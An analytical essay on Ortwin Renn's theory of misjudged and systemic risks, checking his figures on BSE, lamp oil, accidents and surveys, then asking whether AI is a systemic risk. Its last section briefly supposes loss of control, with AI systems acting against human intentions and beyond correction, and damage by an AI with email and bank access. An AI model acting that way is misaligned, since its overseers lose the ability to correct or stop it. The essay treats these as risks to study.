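# Ortwin Renn's "Das Risikoparadox" and the question of whether AI risk is feared too much or too little

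## What does Renn say people fear too much, and what too little?

Ortwin Renn is a German sociologist who studies how societies judge and manage the risks of technology. He held a chair at the University of Stuttgart and later moved to what is now the Research Institute for Sustainability in Potsdam. The institute's notice *New Solutions for Addressing Systemic Risks* (2020) lists him as its scientific director and as co-editor of a special issue of the journal *Risk Analysis* on dangers that spread from one part of society to another. In *Das Risikoparadox* (2014), a book for general readers whose subtitle means "why we fear the wrong things", Renn describes what he calls the risk paradox: people in safe, rich countries worry about many minor dangers and underrate a few much larger ones. Anyone who accepts this claim has to decide whether people worry too much or too little about a new technology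 such as artificial intelligence.

The book has four parts. In the first, Renn uses statistics on cancer, heart disease, food, accidents, suicide and natural disasters to examine what actually threatens people. In the second, he discusses why people fear the wrong things, looking at mental rules of thumb, the media and trust. The third part covers the risks he thinks people underrate. The fourth covers remedies, including sustainable development, social justice and what he calls analytic-deliberative discourse, a procedure that combines expert analysis with structured debate among affected groups and citizens.

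### BSE and lamp oil

Part one opens with pyres of dead cattle and sheep. BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread among cattle through feed made from animal carcasses. People who ate infected beef could contract variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a human form that is also fatal. Renn compares BSE with a danger few readers will have thought about, lamp oil. Small children mistook the brightly coloured, scented oil for juice. Renn writes that since 1990, five people in Germany had died of lamp-oil poisoning and none of vCJD.

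The public reaction was out of proportion to those numbers. Germany's health and agriculture ministers resigned over BSE in January 2001, and the health minister, Andrea Fischer, said the public had lost confidence in her ministry (The Irish Times, *German ministers resign over BSE*). By May 2020 Germany had run about 22 million BSE tests on cattle and found 413 infected animals, according to *Analysis of German BSE Surveillance Data*. Renn cites an estimate by the microbiologist Sucharit Bhakdi that the country was spending at least a billion euros for every vCJD case it avoided, while hospitals lacked money for laboratory work to identify the germs that cause pneumonia and meningitis. Meanwhile, the agency responsible for lamp oil needed years to get a warning, and then a ban on the scented kind, from the EU.

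Other sources support Renn's German counts. BfR's *Two new child fatalities caused by lamp oils!* (2004), a notice from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, also gives five child deaths since 1990, and the National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit's *Variant CJD Cases Worldwide* (2025), a British tally, lists no German case. But Renn also says that about as many people in Europe died of vCJD over 25 years as died from drinking scented lamp oil, and this looks wrong. The British tally has 224 cases in European countries, including 178 in the UK and 29 in France. Nobody has a matching total for lamp oil. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2009) abandoned an EU-wide estimate even of accidents, because national poison centres work too differently, and ECHA's *Annex XV Report* (2015), by the EU's chemicals agency, found no deaths after 2004. If children across the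 EU had died at the German rate, the total would be about thirty. So although lamp oil killed more people than vCJD in Germany, vCJD almost certainly killed far more across Europe.

Two details are also wrong. The children whose deaths the BfR announced in 2004 had swallowed clear, unscented oil, which the existing ban did not cover. Renn's complaint that unscented oil carries no warning was out of date when the book appeared. BfR's *Tightening of trade in lamp oils and grill lighter fluids* describes a compulsory warning that a single sip can cause life-threatening lung damage, along with black, opaque containers. Still, the BfR had called for tougher rules in 2004 and the EU's new labels arrived only in 2010, which is roughly the slowness Renn was complaining about.

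Hindsight is a more serious problem for his example. During the crisis, nobody knew that the toll would stay small. The epidemiologist Roy Anderson at one stage estimated that there would eventually be between 63 and 136,000 British deaths. He later told Prospect magazine that the infectiousness of the material and the time from eating a hamburger to the first symptoms had been unknown. In *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to the British cases and estimated an average incubation period of about twelve years. So most patients in 2000, the peak year, had caught the disease in the late 1980s. A minister looking at those cases in January 2001 could not tell how many more were on the way. Even in 2010, one forecast had a median of 390 further cases and an upper bound of 3,000. The 2025 model gives a 48% chance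 of no further British cases.

The precautions may also have helped to keep the number low. Roberts and colleagues write that controls on the food chain have almost removed the risk of another large outbreak from diet. *Variant Creutzfeldt−Jakob disease* (2020), a report by the EU's disease-control agency, ECDC, links the disease's rarity partly to EU safety measures. Researchers whose work appears in LSHTM's *New findings allay fears over large-scale epidemic of vCJD* calculated that public health measures had cut the worst case for spread through blood transfusion from 900 future deaths to 300.

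The German measures may have saved very few people, since 22 million tests found 413 infected animals. But a low death count after an expensive precaution is weak evidence that the precaution was a mistake. Renn's case is stronger for the later years. Germany gradually raised the minimum age for testing, but it kept testing healthy slaughtered cattle until April 2015, when the British epidemic had been in decline for well over a decade.

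### What became safer

Renn's wider argument holds without the BSE example. The slides for his lecture at a Catholic academy in Hohenheim on 24 June 2025, *Gefühlte Angst oder echte Bedrohung?* ("felt fear or real threat?"), list 4,893 fatal work accidents in Germany in 1960 and 381 in 2023. The actual fall is steeper because the 1960 figure leaves out East Germany, as Renn notes in *The Systemic Risk Perspective* (2022), a book chapter that restates much of his theory in English. Road deaths fell from more than 20,000 in 1972 to fewer than 3,000 in 2023. Germans also drive about 2.6 times as far as they did, so Renn puts the drop in risk per kilometre at a factor of 16.

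Some of Renn's numbers differ between texts. He puts road deaths in 1972 at close to 22,000 in the chapter and at 20,895 in the slides, which makes no difference to his argument. His comparison with Brazil is less reliable, because he gives about 5,000 deaths at work each year in the chapter and 12,239 in the slides.

Renn reports that 9,315 of every 10,000 Germans now reach age 60, compared with 4,300 in Zambia. Yet about 78% of Germans believe that life has become riskier over the past two decades. Renn treats the gap between that belief and the mortality data as the first half of the paradox. But these Germans may be less mistaken than he suggests, since he also argues that a new class of risks has grown while older ones have shrunk. Respondents who had climate change or a banking collapse in mind would be agreeing with him.

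In the Hohenheim lecture, Renn attributed 45 to 65% of all early deaths to four "killers": smoking, drinking, poor diet and lack of exercise. The range is wide and would be hard to narrow, because these habits often occur together and death certificates don't record how much each contributed. By contrast, he said Germans overrate the dangers of chemicals in food and consumer goods, muggings and other crime, and accidents at work or with technology. The dangers he listed as underrated include pathogens, political and social risks, and crises that make one another worse.

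Renn attributes the fall in accident figures to a combination of public awareness, effective regulation and changed behaviour, which suggests that fear of accidents helped make them rare. He thinks this fear has outlived its usefulness and persists because of a cultural memory of what endangered people's grandparents. He may well be right, but a small death toll today cannot by itself show that the worry is wasted, because some of it may sustain the inspections that help prevent accidents.

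### Deaths per what?

Any ranking of dangers depends on how one counts them, and Renn spends a chapter on this before he ranks anything. For example, if a drug raises the risk of stomach bleeding from one patient in 10,000 to two, the change sounds alarming when described as a 100% increase, but not when described in numbers of patients.

His best example, taken from the American risk researchers Evans, Frick and Schwing, compares driving with flying. Driving is more dangerous per kilometre, but flying was more dangerous per hour, at least when they wrote in 1989. Both can be true because the risk per hour is the risk per kilometre multiplied by the speed. For example, a plane that travels ten times as fast as a car and is five times safer per kilometre would be twice as dangerous per hour.

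Renn argues that the choice between deaths per kilometre and deaths per hour should depend on the decision being made, not on whether a person likes planes or cars. Someone travelling between two cities has a fixed distance to cover, so deaths per kilometre is the right measure. Someone choosing between work as a pilot and work as a long-distance lorry driver, with the same hours in transit either way, should compare deaths per hour.

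The subject is difficult enough that Renn himself makes a mistake in a second example, which he borrows from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Adam trades a car that does 12 miles to the gallon for one that does 14, and Beth goes from 30 to 40. Over 10,000 miles, Adam saves 119 gallons and Beth 83. Renn then says that Beth does better when one measures fuel used per distance. This is wrong, because Adam saves about 1.2 gallons per 100 miles and Beth about 0.8. Beth does better only in miles per gallon, or in the percentage by which she cuts her consumption.

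### Complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity

Counting deaths is the easy part. To do anything about them one has to know what caused them, and here Renn separates three obstacles.

Complexity means that many other factors come between a cause and its effect and strengthen or weaken the link, so nobody can identify the cause from the effect alone. In Renn's example of bowel cancer, the tumour does not show whether diet, alcohol or something else produced it, so researchers have to rely on models that other experts dispute.

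Uncertainty concerns whether an expected harm will occur and how severe it will be. Women with breast cancer often receive the same dose of radiation, but some notice almost no effects while others suffer badly. Chance also plays a role in whether cancer develops, since a single molecule can in theory start one but usually does not. Because chance spares some smokers, a grandfather who smoked until he was ninety is a persuasive example but doesn't prove that smoking is harmless.

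Ambiguity is disagreement over what agreed facts mean or whether they are acceptable. Renn's example is genetically modified food. Few experts think it makes people ill, so there is little uncertainty about health. People argue over whether anyone needs it, whether it is hubris, and whether it fits the way they want to live.

That last example does not fit easily on Renn's list of misplaced fears. In the 2022 chapter he reports that more than 67% of Germans were concerned about genetically modified food in 2010, and he asks why they felt threatened by something that was hardly on sale. But if the dispute is about values, as he says in the book, people can object to the technology without expecting it to make them ill, and the best time to object is before it reaches the shops. Mortality figures can correct a mistake about health, but they are much less relevant to someone who understands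 the health evidence and still does not want the product.

### Systemic risks

Renn thinks the dangers people underrate are mostly systemic risks. He defines a systemic risk as one that can threaten the functioning of a system society depends on, such as energy, water, food, health care, finance or the internet, possibly so badly that it cannot recover quickly. Deaths still count, but the main concern is whether the system keeps working.

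He contrasts this with conventional risk, for which his standard example is the car. A crash happens at one place and time, its causes are fairly clear, and one set of authorities can require better brakes and better-trained drivers. Systemic risks, by contrast, are complex in the sense above, and experts can often explain an event afterwards but could not have predicted it. The same cause may lead to different effects in different circumstances, and nobody knows exactly which circumstances matter, so the uncertainty is more than a margin of error. Systemic risks also spread across countries and sectors, so no single regulator is responsible for them.

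Renn's book opens with BSE as a case of exaggerated fear, but his 2022 chapter, published eight years later, uses it as a small model of how systemic risks spread. In the chapter, Renn says that the major risk lay more with the institutions that dealt with the disease than with health. The trouble spread from health to the economy, then to politics, and then to the food-safety agencies, which governments rebuilt, and the perceived risk grew at each step. Both readings can be true, but the second makes the ministers' alarm look less foolish, since a loss of public trust can do real damage regardless of the number of deaths.

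Tipping points trouble Renn most. Up to a threshold, people who take the risk get only encouragement. Before the financial crisis of 2008, traders knew that they were inflating assets with no real value behind them, and each expected to get out before the collapse. Past the threshold, the damage comes almost at once and may be irreversible. People ordinarily learn by trial and error, which fails when the first clear error does damage they can't undo. Societies would have to change course while everything still seemed to be going well.

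In *Das Risikoparadox* Renn sorts systemic risks into three groups: threats to the environment, failures of governance in the economy and society, and the side effects of social modernisation. In Hohenheim he listed the risks in each group for 2025, and artificial intelligence was not among them. The environmental risks were climate change and the loss of species. The governance failures were corruption, political polarisation and the return of imperial power politics. The side effects of modernisation were the gap between rich and poor countries, radicalisation spreading into mainstream society, and threats to cultural identity.

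Renn calls such risks attenuated, meaning that they receive less public attention than their size warrants. The term comes from a theory he developed in the late 1980s with Roger Kasperson, Rob Goble and others, in which public communication can make a risk seem larger or smaller than it is. His main example is climate change, which fits the term awkwardly because few subjects have had more summits. Renn concedes that people know how large the problem is. His evidence that they still don't take it seriously enough is the slow pace of action, such as the rise in the share of renewable energy worldwide from 7% in 1998 to only 11% some twenty years later. The term thus comes to cover both dangers that people overlook and dangers that they see clearly but fail to act on.

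In the conclusions of his 2025 lecture, Renn said that people underrate some systemic risks and tolerate others with a shrug ("achselzuckend") as threats that nobody can escape. Earlier in the lecture, he said that systemic risks set off many fears, often with little connection to the real threat. This account is more believable than simple ignorance, but harder to test. A poll in which most people say they are worried about a systemic risk would count against the claim that they underrate it, but not against the claim that they are worried and resigned. To test the second claim, one would have to look at what people and their governments are prepared to do.

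## Why, on his account, do people misjudge risks, and is he right?

Renn attributes the risk paradox to mental habits that people need in daily life but that work badly on dangers nobody can see, rather than to stupidity. He summarized the argument in a talk to engineers in Munich in January 2014, partly taken from *Das Risikoparadox*. The text appears in Kemfert and Renn (2014), *Reden zum 22. Bayerischen Ingenieuretag 2014*, alongside a talk on energy policy by the economist Claudia Kemfert.

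### From information to judgement

Renn starts with attention. He assumes that people ignore more than 99% of the signals that reach them each day, though he admits there are no reliable figures. They notice what seems important to them, and he gives four reasons why something might seem important. It may help them find their way in the world (orientation), show them what they can do (ability to act), serve their interests or those of people close to them (benefit), or fit their picture of who they are (identity).

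Orientation used to come largely from experience. Someone who repeatedly got stomach cramps from a food stopped eating it. This no longer works for many modern dangers, because only complicated models connect the cause with the effect, and the companies that create a risk are a long way from the consumers who bear it. People have to rely on experts whose statements they can't check, and they fall back on four rules of thumb that psychologists have studied in detail:

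- Availability: people judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember a case of it.
- Anchoring: they start from what they already believe, or from the first figure they meet, and don't move far from it.
- Representativeness: they treat a striking case as typical, and a coincidence in time or place as cause and effect.
- Affect: they let liking or disgust stand in for a judgement of the danger.

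Interests and self-image affect how people use these rules. A smoker looks for information that makes smoking seem a small and manageable risk, while a non-smoker prefers information that confirms it is wise not to smoke. Renn also imagines someone who reads that dark chocolate is less healthy than she had thought. She can doubt the source, look for an article she likes better or decide that the matter isn't important.

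Rules of thumb are also fast, and someone who questioned every comparison with past experience would never act. In Renn's example of a fast conclusion that goes wrong, people read that a new germ in vegetables has made many others ill, and they stop eating vegetables. He thinks an unbalanced diet is a much greater danger than the small chance of infection, but that depends on how long they avoid vegetables. A poor diet does harm over years and an outbreak usually lasts weeks, so giving up salad for a month matters very little.

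People also consider whether they chose a risk, whether they can control it, how dreadful its consequences would be, whether its source is natural, and whether the people who bear it also get the benefit. In a 2021 interview with a BfR magazine, Renn used such factors to explain why people take smoking and drinking lightly but are afraid of pesticides. They decide whether to smoke, but nobody asks for their consent to pesticides.

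### Looming and creeping danger

There are too many of these features to weigh one by one, so Renn argues that cultures have developed ready-made patterns that let people classify a new danger quickly. One pattern is looming danger, a technical disaster that could happen at any moment and leave no time to react, such as an accident at a nuclear power station. People fear the randomness itself, so telling them that the probability is tiny doesn't reassure them much.

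Renn considers creeping danger the most important pattern for present-day health risks. People can't sense such a danger and have to judge it by what others tell them. It acts after a long delay, through a complicated chain of causes. His examples are low doses of radiation, food additives, pesticides and genetically modified plants and animals. People often blame such dangers for things they can't otherwise explain, such as a child's cancer or a cluster of allergies in one region.

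How people then respond depends on whom they trust. For example, a shopper may wonder about pesticide residues on apples. If she trusts the food-safety agency, she can weigh the risk it reports against the price, taste and vitamins. If she trusts nobody, she demands zero risk, and either gives up sprayed fruit or campaigns for a ban. If she thinks somebody is probably telling the truth but can't tell who, she chooses between the agency, the manufacturer and an environmental group by outward signs of credibility, such as how independent each seems.

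This explains why publishing more safety data often fails to calm people. Someone who trusts nobody has already rejected the sources of the new data.

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found that people study the arguments when a subject matters to them, and rely on outward signs when it doesn't. Renn adds that with creeping dangers, even people who care a great deal have to rely on outward signs, because they can't check the arguments in detail. He concludes that chance decides which argument makes the greater impression, since most of these signs are related to the truth only by accident. This goes too far, because a record of past accuracy, a lack of financial interest and agreement among independent laboratories are also outward signs, and all are better guides than chance. Renn himself has to assume that some signs are reliable, because he wants people to believe climate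 scientists whose work few of them can check.

Finally, people compare their view with those of family, friends and colleagues, and may keep quiet about an opinion that nobody around them shares. Comparing views doesn't help much with creeping dangers, because their friends know no more than they do. So they turn to the media. But Renn says journalists also find it hard to tell which side of a scientific dispute is tenable, and they tend to present all the positions side by side. Their audience then concludes that the scientists have no idea, or that some interest group has bought them.

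Renn says that these steps happen at once and reinforce one another, and that he puts them in order only to make them easier to follow. Research supports each step, but the account as a whole is hard to test because a theory with so many interacting causes can explain almost any fear after the event. It is more useful where it makes a definite prediction, such as that people will worry more about a risk others impose on them than about an equal risk they have chosen.

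### *Gefühlte Wahrheiten*

Distrust is one element of the 2014 talk and the main subject of a later book. Renn first published it with Rowohlt in 2017 as *Zeit der Verunsicherung* ("time of insecurity"), to explain what drives people to populism. He revised it for another publisher as *Gefühlte Wahrheiten* ("felt truths") in 2019, and updated it for a third edition in 2023 with new material on Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine. Many of its examples come from risk research, and some passages come from *Das Risikoparadox*. But the book is about truth and trust and does not rank risks, so it is not evidence that people overrate or underrate any particular danger.

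Renn uses "felt truth" to mean a sincere statement about one's own experience. If one person says that a room is cold and another says that it is too warm, both can be right. Other claims can be checked. When Donald Trump's press secretary said that the crowd at the 2017 inauguration was the largest ever, anyone could compare a photograph of it with one from 2009 and count. No accepted method can settle a third kind of claim, such as "humans are aggressive by nature". Renn denies that people may therefore choose whichever truth they like.

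Renn gives several reasons why people rely on felt truths when they should check the facts. They no longer have direct experience of many things they have to judge. They doubt that political and business elites still look after their interests, and they find the elites' explanations complicated and unconvincing. Many also live in echo chambers, where they mostly hear from people who already agree with them.

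Honest disagreement among scientists can make this worse. During the pandemic, virologists warned against relaxing the restrictions, while economists and education researchers wanted to relax them step by step. Each group gave advice from its own field, but many people were confused and looked for certainty elsewhere.

Conspiracy stories offer that certainty. Renn reports that about 11% of Germans believe secret powers control the world, and that another 19% think it likely that such powers are at least plotting in the background. He says few believers are mentally ill, but most feel powerless and see themselves as losers from globalisation, digital work and the move to greener living. A conspiracy story gives them a clear account of what is going on, relief from their own setbacks and the company of people who agree. These attractions are close to the orientation, ability to act and identity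 he discussed in the 2014 talk, so Renn is applying much the same psychology to a new subject.

His figures are less clear-cut than his argument. He writes that about 15% of Germans deny or ignore man-made climate change, but the surveys in his footnote give figures for sceptics from about 7% to 21%, depending on the question. He also says countries that ignored early warnings about Covid-19 had far more deaths. This fits the figures for April 2020 in the United States and Sweden, where deaths were 32% above normal, Germany (14%) and Taiwan (2%). But in Brazil, whose president dismissed the virus, deaths were only 16% above normal.

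Renn advises readers to learn why populist messages attract people, to be sceptical of explanations that feel right at once, and to weigh the evidence before they take a political position. Sometimes they will have to accept that they don't know. The book ends with a ten-point programme for personal use. In the Munich talk he similarly recommended checking whether one of the familiar distortions has influenced one's conclusion.

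This advice helps people with errors they can catch in themselves. It helps the shopper with the apples less, because she can understand the availability and affect heuristics and still be unable to tell which toxicologist is right.

### Are simple rules the problem?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a former director at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, rejects the view that people are hopeless at dealing with risk. He holds that simple rules of thumb often beat experts' complicated models, especially when much is uncertain. Renn agrees that this is true in everyday life and in some difficult decisions. But he argues that rules of thumb exist for speed and mislead people who apply them to complex problems.

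Gigerenzer disputes this. In an essay in *Risikokompetenz* (2022), by Bonß, Raupp and colleagues, he writes that complex problems do not always require complex solutions, and that overcomplicated systems such as financial derivatives are hard to understand and easy to abuse. He also considers experts part of the problem, because many can't explain risks properly or have interests of their own.

One of Gigerenzer's examples is a British drug-safety committee that warned that a new generation of contraceptive pills doubled the risk of thrombosis. The risk had risen from one woman in 7,000 to two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and an estimated 13,000 additional abortions followed in England and Wales within a year. Pregnancy and abortion carry a higher risk of thrombosis than the new pills did. Gigerenzer blames the panic on the committee and the press, which gave the relative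 increase, rather than on the women. He thinks that simply asking how large the absolute increase was would have prevented it. Renn gives much the same warning about percentages in *Das Risikoparadox*.

Gigerenzer also gives an example in which following intuition led to deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and he estimates that about 1,600 of them died on the roads as a result, six times the number of passengers killed on the four planes. He attributes this to an unconscious rule to avoid situations in which many people could die at once. This rule is close to Renn's idea of looming danger, so the two men agree that intuition can mislead.

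Part of their dispute comes from using one word for both an instinct, such as avoiding planes, and a rule that someone has designed and tested. A limit on how much banks may borrow is simple and may well work better than a sophisticated risk model, but nobody arrives at it by gut feeling. Renn is right that untrained intuition is a poor guide to systemic risks, but it doesn't follow that the best protection against them is complicated.

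### A risk society?

Ulrich Beck, a German sociologist, argued in *Risikogesellschaft* ("risk society", 1986) that advanced industrial societies systematically produce risks along with their wealth. The Chernobyl reactor exploded five months before the book came out. This was too late to influence the argument, but the accident seemed to confirm it. Beck's work is a problem for Renn's mortality figures, because new dangers may not show up in statistics on familiar ones.

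Chernobyl is a good example. Soziopolis' *Beck to the Future*, an essay by Veit Braun and Vicky Kluzik for the book's fortieth anniversary, gives about 50 deaths from radiation poisoning and several thousand from later effects. Doctors could identify the people who died of radiation poisoning, but the later deaths are estimated because, as in Renn's example of bowel cancer, a tumour doesn't show its cause. The sociologist Wolfgang Bonß, in his contribution to Bonß and colleagues, makes a related point about the insurers' formula, which multiplies the expected damage by its probability. It works well for car insurance, where companies have long experience of claims, but less well for nuclear power, where people can dispute both numbers.

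In the Munich talk, Renn answers Beck bluntly that people today know more about risks than any earlier generation and can effectively limit most of those that threaten their health and lives. He says they don't live in a risk society in Beck's negative sense but have merely grown fond of believing they do, and they live rather well with that belief.

The long fall in accidental deaths supports Renn. But in his theory of systemic risk he accepts much of Beck's case, because he too thinks that modern societies produce dangers that don't show up in past death counts. He told the BfR in an interview that societies did not yet have the right instruments for systemic risks. The two still disagree, largely about hazardous substances in everyday life. Beck thought that a great many of them threatened health and ecosystems, while Renn thinks that regulators have made food much safer and that people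 fear the chemicals in it too much.

### What death counts leave out

The American psychologist Paul Slovic, who studied risk perception for decades, found that people judge risks by consent, control and dread as well as expected deaths. He saw some wisdom in this. If he is right, public fear can differ from mortality figures without being mistaken.

The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the writer Nathalie Weidenfeld defend a similar view in the collection by Bonß and colleagues. They argue that nobody may impose additional risks on some people to protect others, even if this would reduce the total number of deaths. A death total leaves out who bears the risk, and also how much life people lose. The heatwave of 2003 killed between 40,000 and 75,000 people in Europe, but in France deaths then fell slightly below normal for a time, probably because many of the victims would otherwise have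 died within days, weeks or months.

Renn accepts that such things matter. He cites Slovic for several features on his own list, and says that how fairly risks and benefits are distributed affects how large a risk seems and, above all, whether people find it acceptable. The distinction between size and acceptability largely answers the objection. As with genetically modified food, people can object to pesticide residues without overrating the harm. But if a survey asks only whether they are worried, those who say yes may be objecting in this way or may be mistaken about the danger, so worry alone doesn't show that people have overrated it.

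Gigerenzer doubts that control belongs on the list. If people feared flying because they can't control the plane, he says, car passengers should be frightened too, and few of them are. He thinks the prospect of many people dying together explains more. The car passengers are a good counterexample, but his own explanation doesn't account for the fear of pesticides, which don't kill many people at once.

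### What Germans worry about now

For its consumer monitor, BfR (2025) commissioned a telephone survey of 1,003 German speakers aged 16 or over, reached on random landline and mobile numbers between 13 and 22 May 2025. Respondents were asked to name up to three of the greatest health risks for consumers, without being given a list. Unwanted substances in general came first with 41%, followed by plastics with 17%, and 7% named pesticides. An unhealthy diet and lifestyle and particular nutrients such as sugar, fat and salt were each named by 10%. Only 5% named alcohol and 5% nicotine.

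This looks like Renn's pattern, with his "killers" far behind chemicals. But the interviewers had described a consumer as someone who buys or uses food, toiletries, clothes or toys, so respondents were unlikely to think of cigarettes. The ranking also changes: in BfR's *Lebensmittel und Alltagsprodukte* (2022), sugar, fat and salt ranked first and an unhealthy lifestyle and diet second, much closer to what Renn would recommend. An open question mostly measures what comes to mind at the time, so the answers may reflect recent news more than a lasting order of fears.

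Interviewers in 2025 also asked about particular topics:

| Topic | Share worried |
|---|---|
| Microplastics in food | 67% |
| Antibiotic resistance | 63% |
| Pesticide residues in food | 50% |
| Food hygiene at home | 11% |
| Raw milk | 10% |

The low figures fit Renn's account well, since people control their own kitchens and raw milk seems natural. Only 26% had heard of Campylobacter, the most commonly reported cause of bacterial food poisoning in the EU. This supports his claim that people underrate germs.

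The worry about microplastics goes beyond the evidence. BfR's *Mikroplastik* (2025) reports no reliable indications of a risk to human health so far, but adds that scientists cannot yet give a final verdict. Fewer people worry about pesticides than the institute's own publicity suggests. BfR's *Die Mär vom giftigen Apfel*, an article about the fear of residues, says that surveys consistently find two-thirds of people worried. In May 2025, half were worried, or 61% of those who had heard of the subject.

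Distrust can't explain all of this worry. In the same survey, 66% trusted scientists to protect consumers' health, so at least 16% both trusted scientists and worried about residues. BfR's *Stellenwert von Chemikalien im Alltag* (2026), based on a separate survey, found that Germans see both benefits and health risks in everyday chemicals. They are more like the shopper who weighs the two than the one who demands zero risk.

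It is unclear from Renn's account whether people would fear antibiotic resistance or neglect it. It is invisible, slow and hard to trace, so it fits his description of a creeping danger, which people tend to fear. But it also spreads across borders and could undermine health care, like the systemic risks he says people neglect. In his interview with the BfR, Renn says that people who would have to change their own habits interpret scientific uncertainty in their own favour. Someone used to wrapping everything in plastic, for example, will play down the harm to the environment. This suggests that most people have less reason to play down antibiotic resistance, which they can blame on doctors and farmers, than climate change, which may require them to drive and heat less.

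## What has Renn said about digital technology and AI, and is AI a systemic risk in his sense?

It is hard to say how Renn would classify artificial intelligence, partly because he has written so little about it. Most of his work on digital technology concerns sustainability, data and jobs. He seems to have published nothing on the most advanced AI models or on loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them.

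### From virtual space to workplace safety

Renn gave virtual space a chapter in *Das Risikoparadox* in 2014. In 2020 he presented a paper on digital technology, written with his colleagues Grischa Beier and Pia-Johanna Schweizer, at the German government's Digital Summit. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *Digitalisation creates opportunities and risks for sustainability* (2020) summarises it. Renn and his colleagues see benefits and dangers in the same developments. Video calls save travel, but the digital sector emits a great deal of carbon dioxide. Anonymity on social media lets people speak without fear of reprisals, but it also lets them insult and threaten each other. They mention AI as a benefit because it can help with the complicated logistics of turning one industry's waste into another's raw material.

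According to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *The Opportunities and Risks of Digitalisation for Sustainable Development* (2021), a journal article by the same authors that year warned that digital services can commit a society to a path that is difficult to reverse unless somebody notices early. The article recommended precaution, professional technology assessment and involving the people affected in writing the rules. The warning about hard-to-reverse paths is the part of Renn's digital work most relevant to advanced AI, although it concerns digital services in general.

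Renn also co-edited *DiDaT Weißbuch* (Scholz, Beckedahl and colleagues, 2021), the report of a large project on digital data. More than 150 experts from research and practice spent two years looking for unintended consequences, which they called "Unseens", in areas such as transport, health, farming and social media. The editors argue that the effects of conventional technologies follow largely from how engineers build them, but that digital technology leaves people unusually free to decide how to use it. This is plausible for a database or a phone app, but less convincing for large AI models. Developers can decide who gets access to a model, but they train it on huge amounts of data and do not specify each behaviour, so they can't simply choose what it will do in every situation.

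In his other texts AI is again mostly a tool. Schweizer and Renn's five-page chapter *Die Identifizierung von Emerging Risks durch KI* (2021) is about using AI to detect new risks. In *Risks and opportunities of the digital transformation*, Renn, Beier and Matthess mention AI, alongside big data and blockchain, as something that could help people reuse materials. They are mainly concerned about the gap between rich and poor countries, noting that five countries accounted for 74% of the world's robot installations in 2018. Renn's *KI und Arbeitsschutz* (2023) is a one-page editorial on AI and safety at work, described in its subtitle as a sober assessment of opportunities and risks.

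Renn's recent work on crises that worsen one another gives AI no larger place than before. *New Challenges for Risk Governance* (Renn, 2025) names Covid-19, extreme weather, the wars in Ukraine and Palestine, food shortages, inflation and energy prices. His Hohenheim list that year omits AI, but this doesn't show that he thinks AI is harmless, because the list also omits financial crises, one of his standard examples of a systemic risk.

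### Does AI fit his definition?

Renn has not applied his definition of systemic risk to AI, so any verdict based on it is an inference and not his own view. In Hohenheim, he listed six features of systemic risks: interconnection, effects across borders, cascades from one sector to another, deep uncertainty, tipping points, and room for conflicting interpretations.

AI is clearly interconnected, because companies build the same general-purpose model into many products. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) describe four levels at which this can go wrong. A single popular model may fail, or several models may fail in the same way at the same time. Models may also create feedback loops inside large online platforms, or weaken institutions that come to depend on them, such as the police and banks. For example, if employers buy recruitment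 software from different firms that all use the same model, and that model undervalues foreign qualifications, the employers may all reject applicants who have them.

Renn told the BfR in an interview that people underrate some systemic risks because the effects appear in a different area and so drop out of view. The recruitment example also illustrates this, since the software firm would see satisfied customers and each employer would see only its own rejections.

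AI also crosses borders easily. When a developer in California changes a model, it can change for users in Germany the same day. Hardware creates a further dependence. Renn and colleagues report that the big computer brands outsource 80% of their manufacturing to only five suppliers, in North America, Taiwan and mainland China.

Accounts of how such cascades would unfold are partly conjecture. Hacker and colleagues describe how a cyberattack on a critical point in the financial system could stop payments, corrupt data and destroy confidence, until banks run short of cash. The cascade could start within minutes or hours. AI could help the attackers find a way in, but it could also help defenders fix the weakness first, so the possibility of such a cascade doesn't show that AI makes it more likely.

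In Hohenheim, Renn distinguished between two kinds of uncertainty, chance variation and a lack of knowledge about causes. A chatbot that answers a medical question correctly today and wrongly tomorrow shows chance variation, which a tester can measure by asking the question a thousand times and counting the errors. But nobody has a reliable way to calculate how likely an AI system with access to a company's email and bank account is to do serious damage in situations that no tester had thought of. This is deep uncertainty. Stoppel (2026), in *KI außer Kontrolle*, reported for the German news channel n-tv that experts had catalogued AI's possible risks, from deepfakes to a hypothetical superintelligence, but that the size of the danger often remained unclear. AI therefore has the uncertainty of a systemic risk, though this also means that the danger could be smaller than people fear.

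Tipping points are the weakest part of the case. One possible tipping point is the gradual loss of human skills. The Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences volume that contains Schweizer and Renn's chapter (BBAW, 2021) also includes an essay on automation by Isabella Hermann and Günter Stock. They write that pilots tend to get worse at navigating and diagnosing faults as automation increases, which is why American and European aviation authorities emphasise manual flying in training. If AI ran a country's power grid for long enough, there might be nobody left who could take over in an emergency. But the aviation example also suggests that practice can prevent this.

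Loss of control would be a much sharper tipping point, since by definition people could no longer correct the error. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or where it lies. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, conclude from their review of academic literature that systemic risks from AI tend to build up gradually rather than arrive suddenly. Even if that is true of discrimination or job losses, it may not be true of loss of control.

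AI leaves plenty of room for conflicting interpretations. For example, an AI system that detects skin cancer may work less well on dark skin. Better data can reduce the difference, but another contribution to the BBAW volume notes that some conditions are inherently harder to diagnose in some groups. It suggests that regulators might then approve a method only for certain groups. Two doctors who agree on every error rate could still disagree about whether this is responsible, because it protects patients from a bad test, or unfair, because it gives only some patients a useful one.

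People also disagree about which dangers deserve attention. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have warned about the end of humanity. In *KI*, an article from the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW), three researchers respond by discussing the harm AI can do now. Researchers connected with *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, a project at the German technology assessment institute ITAS, have examined the unstated assumptions behind such warnings.

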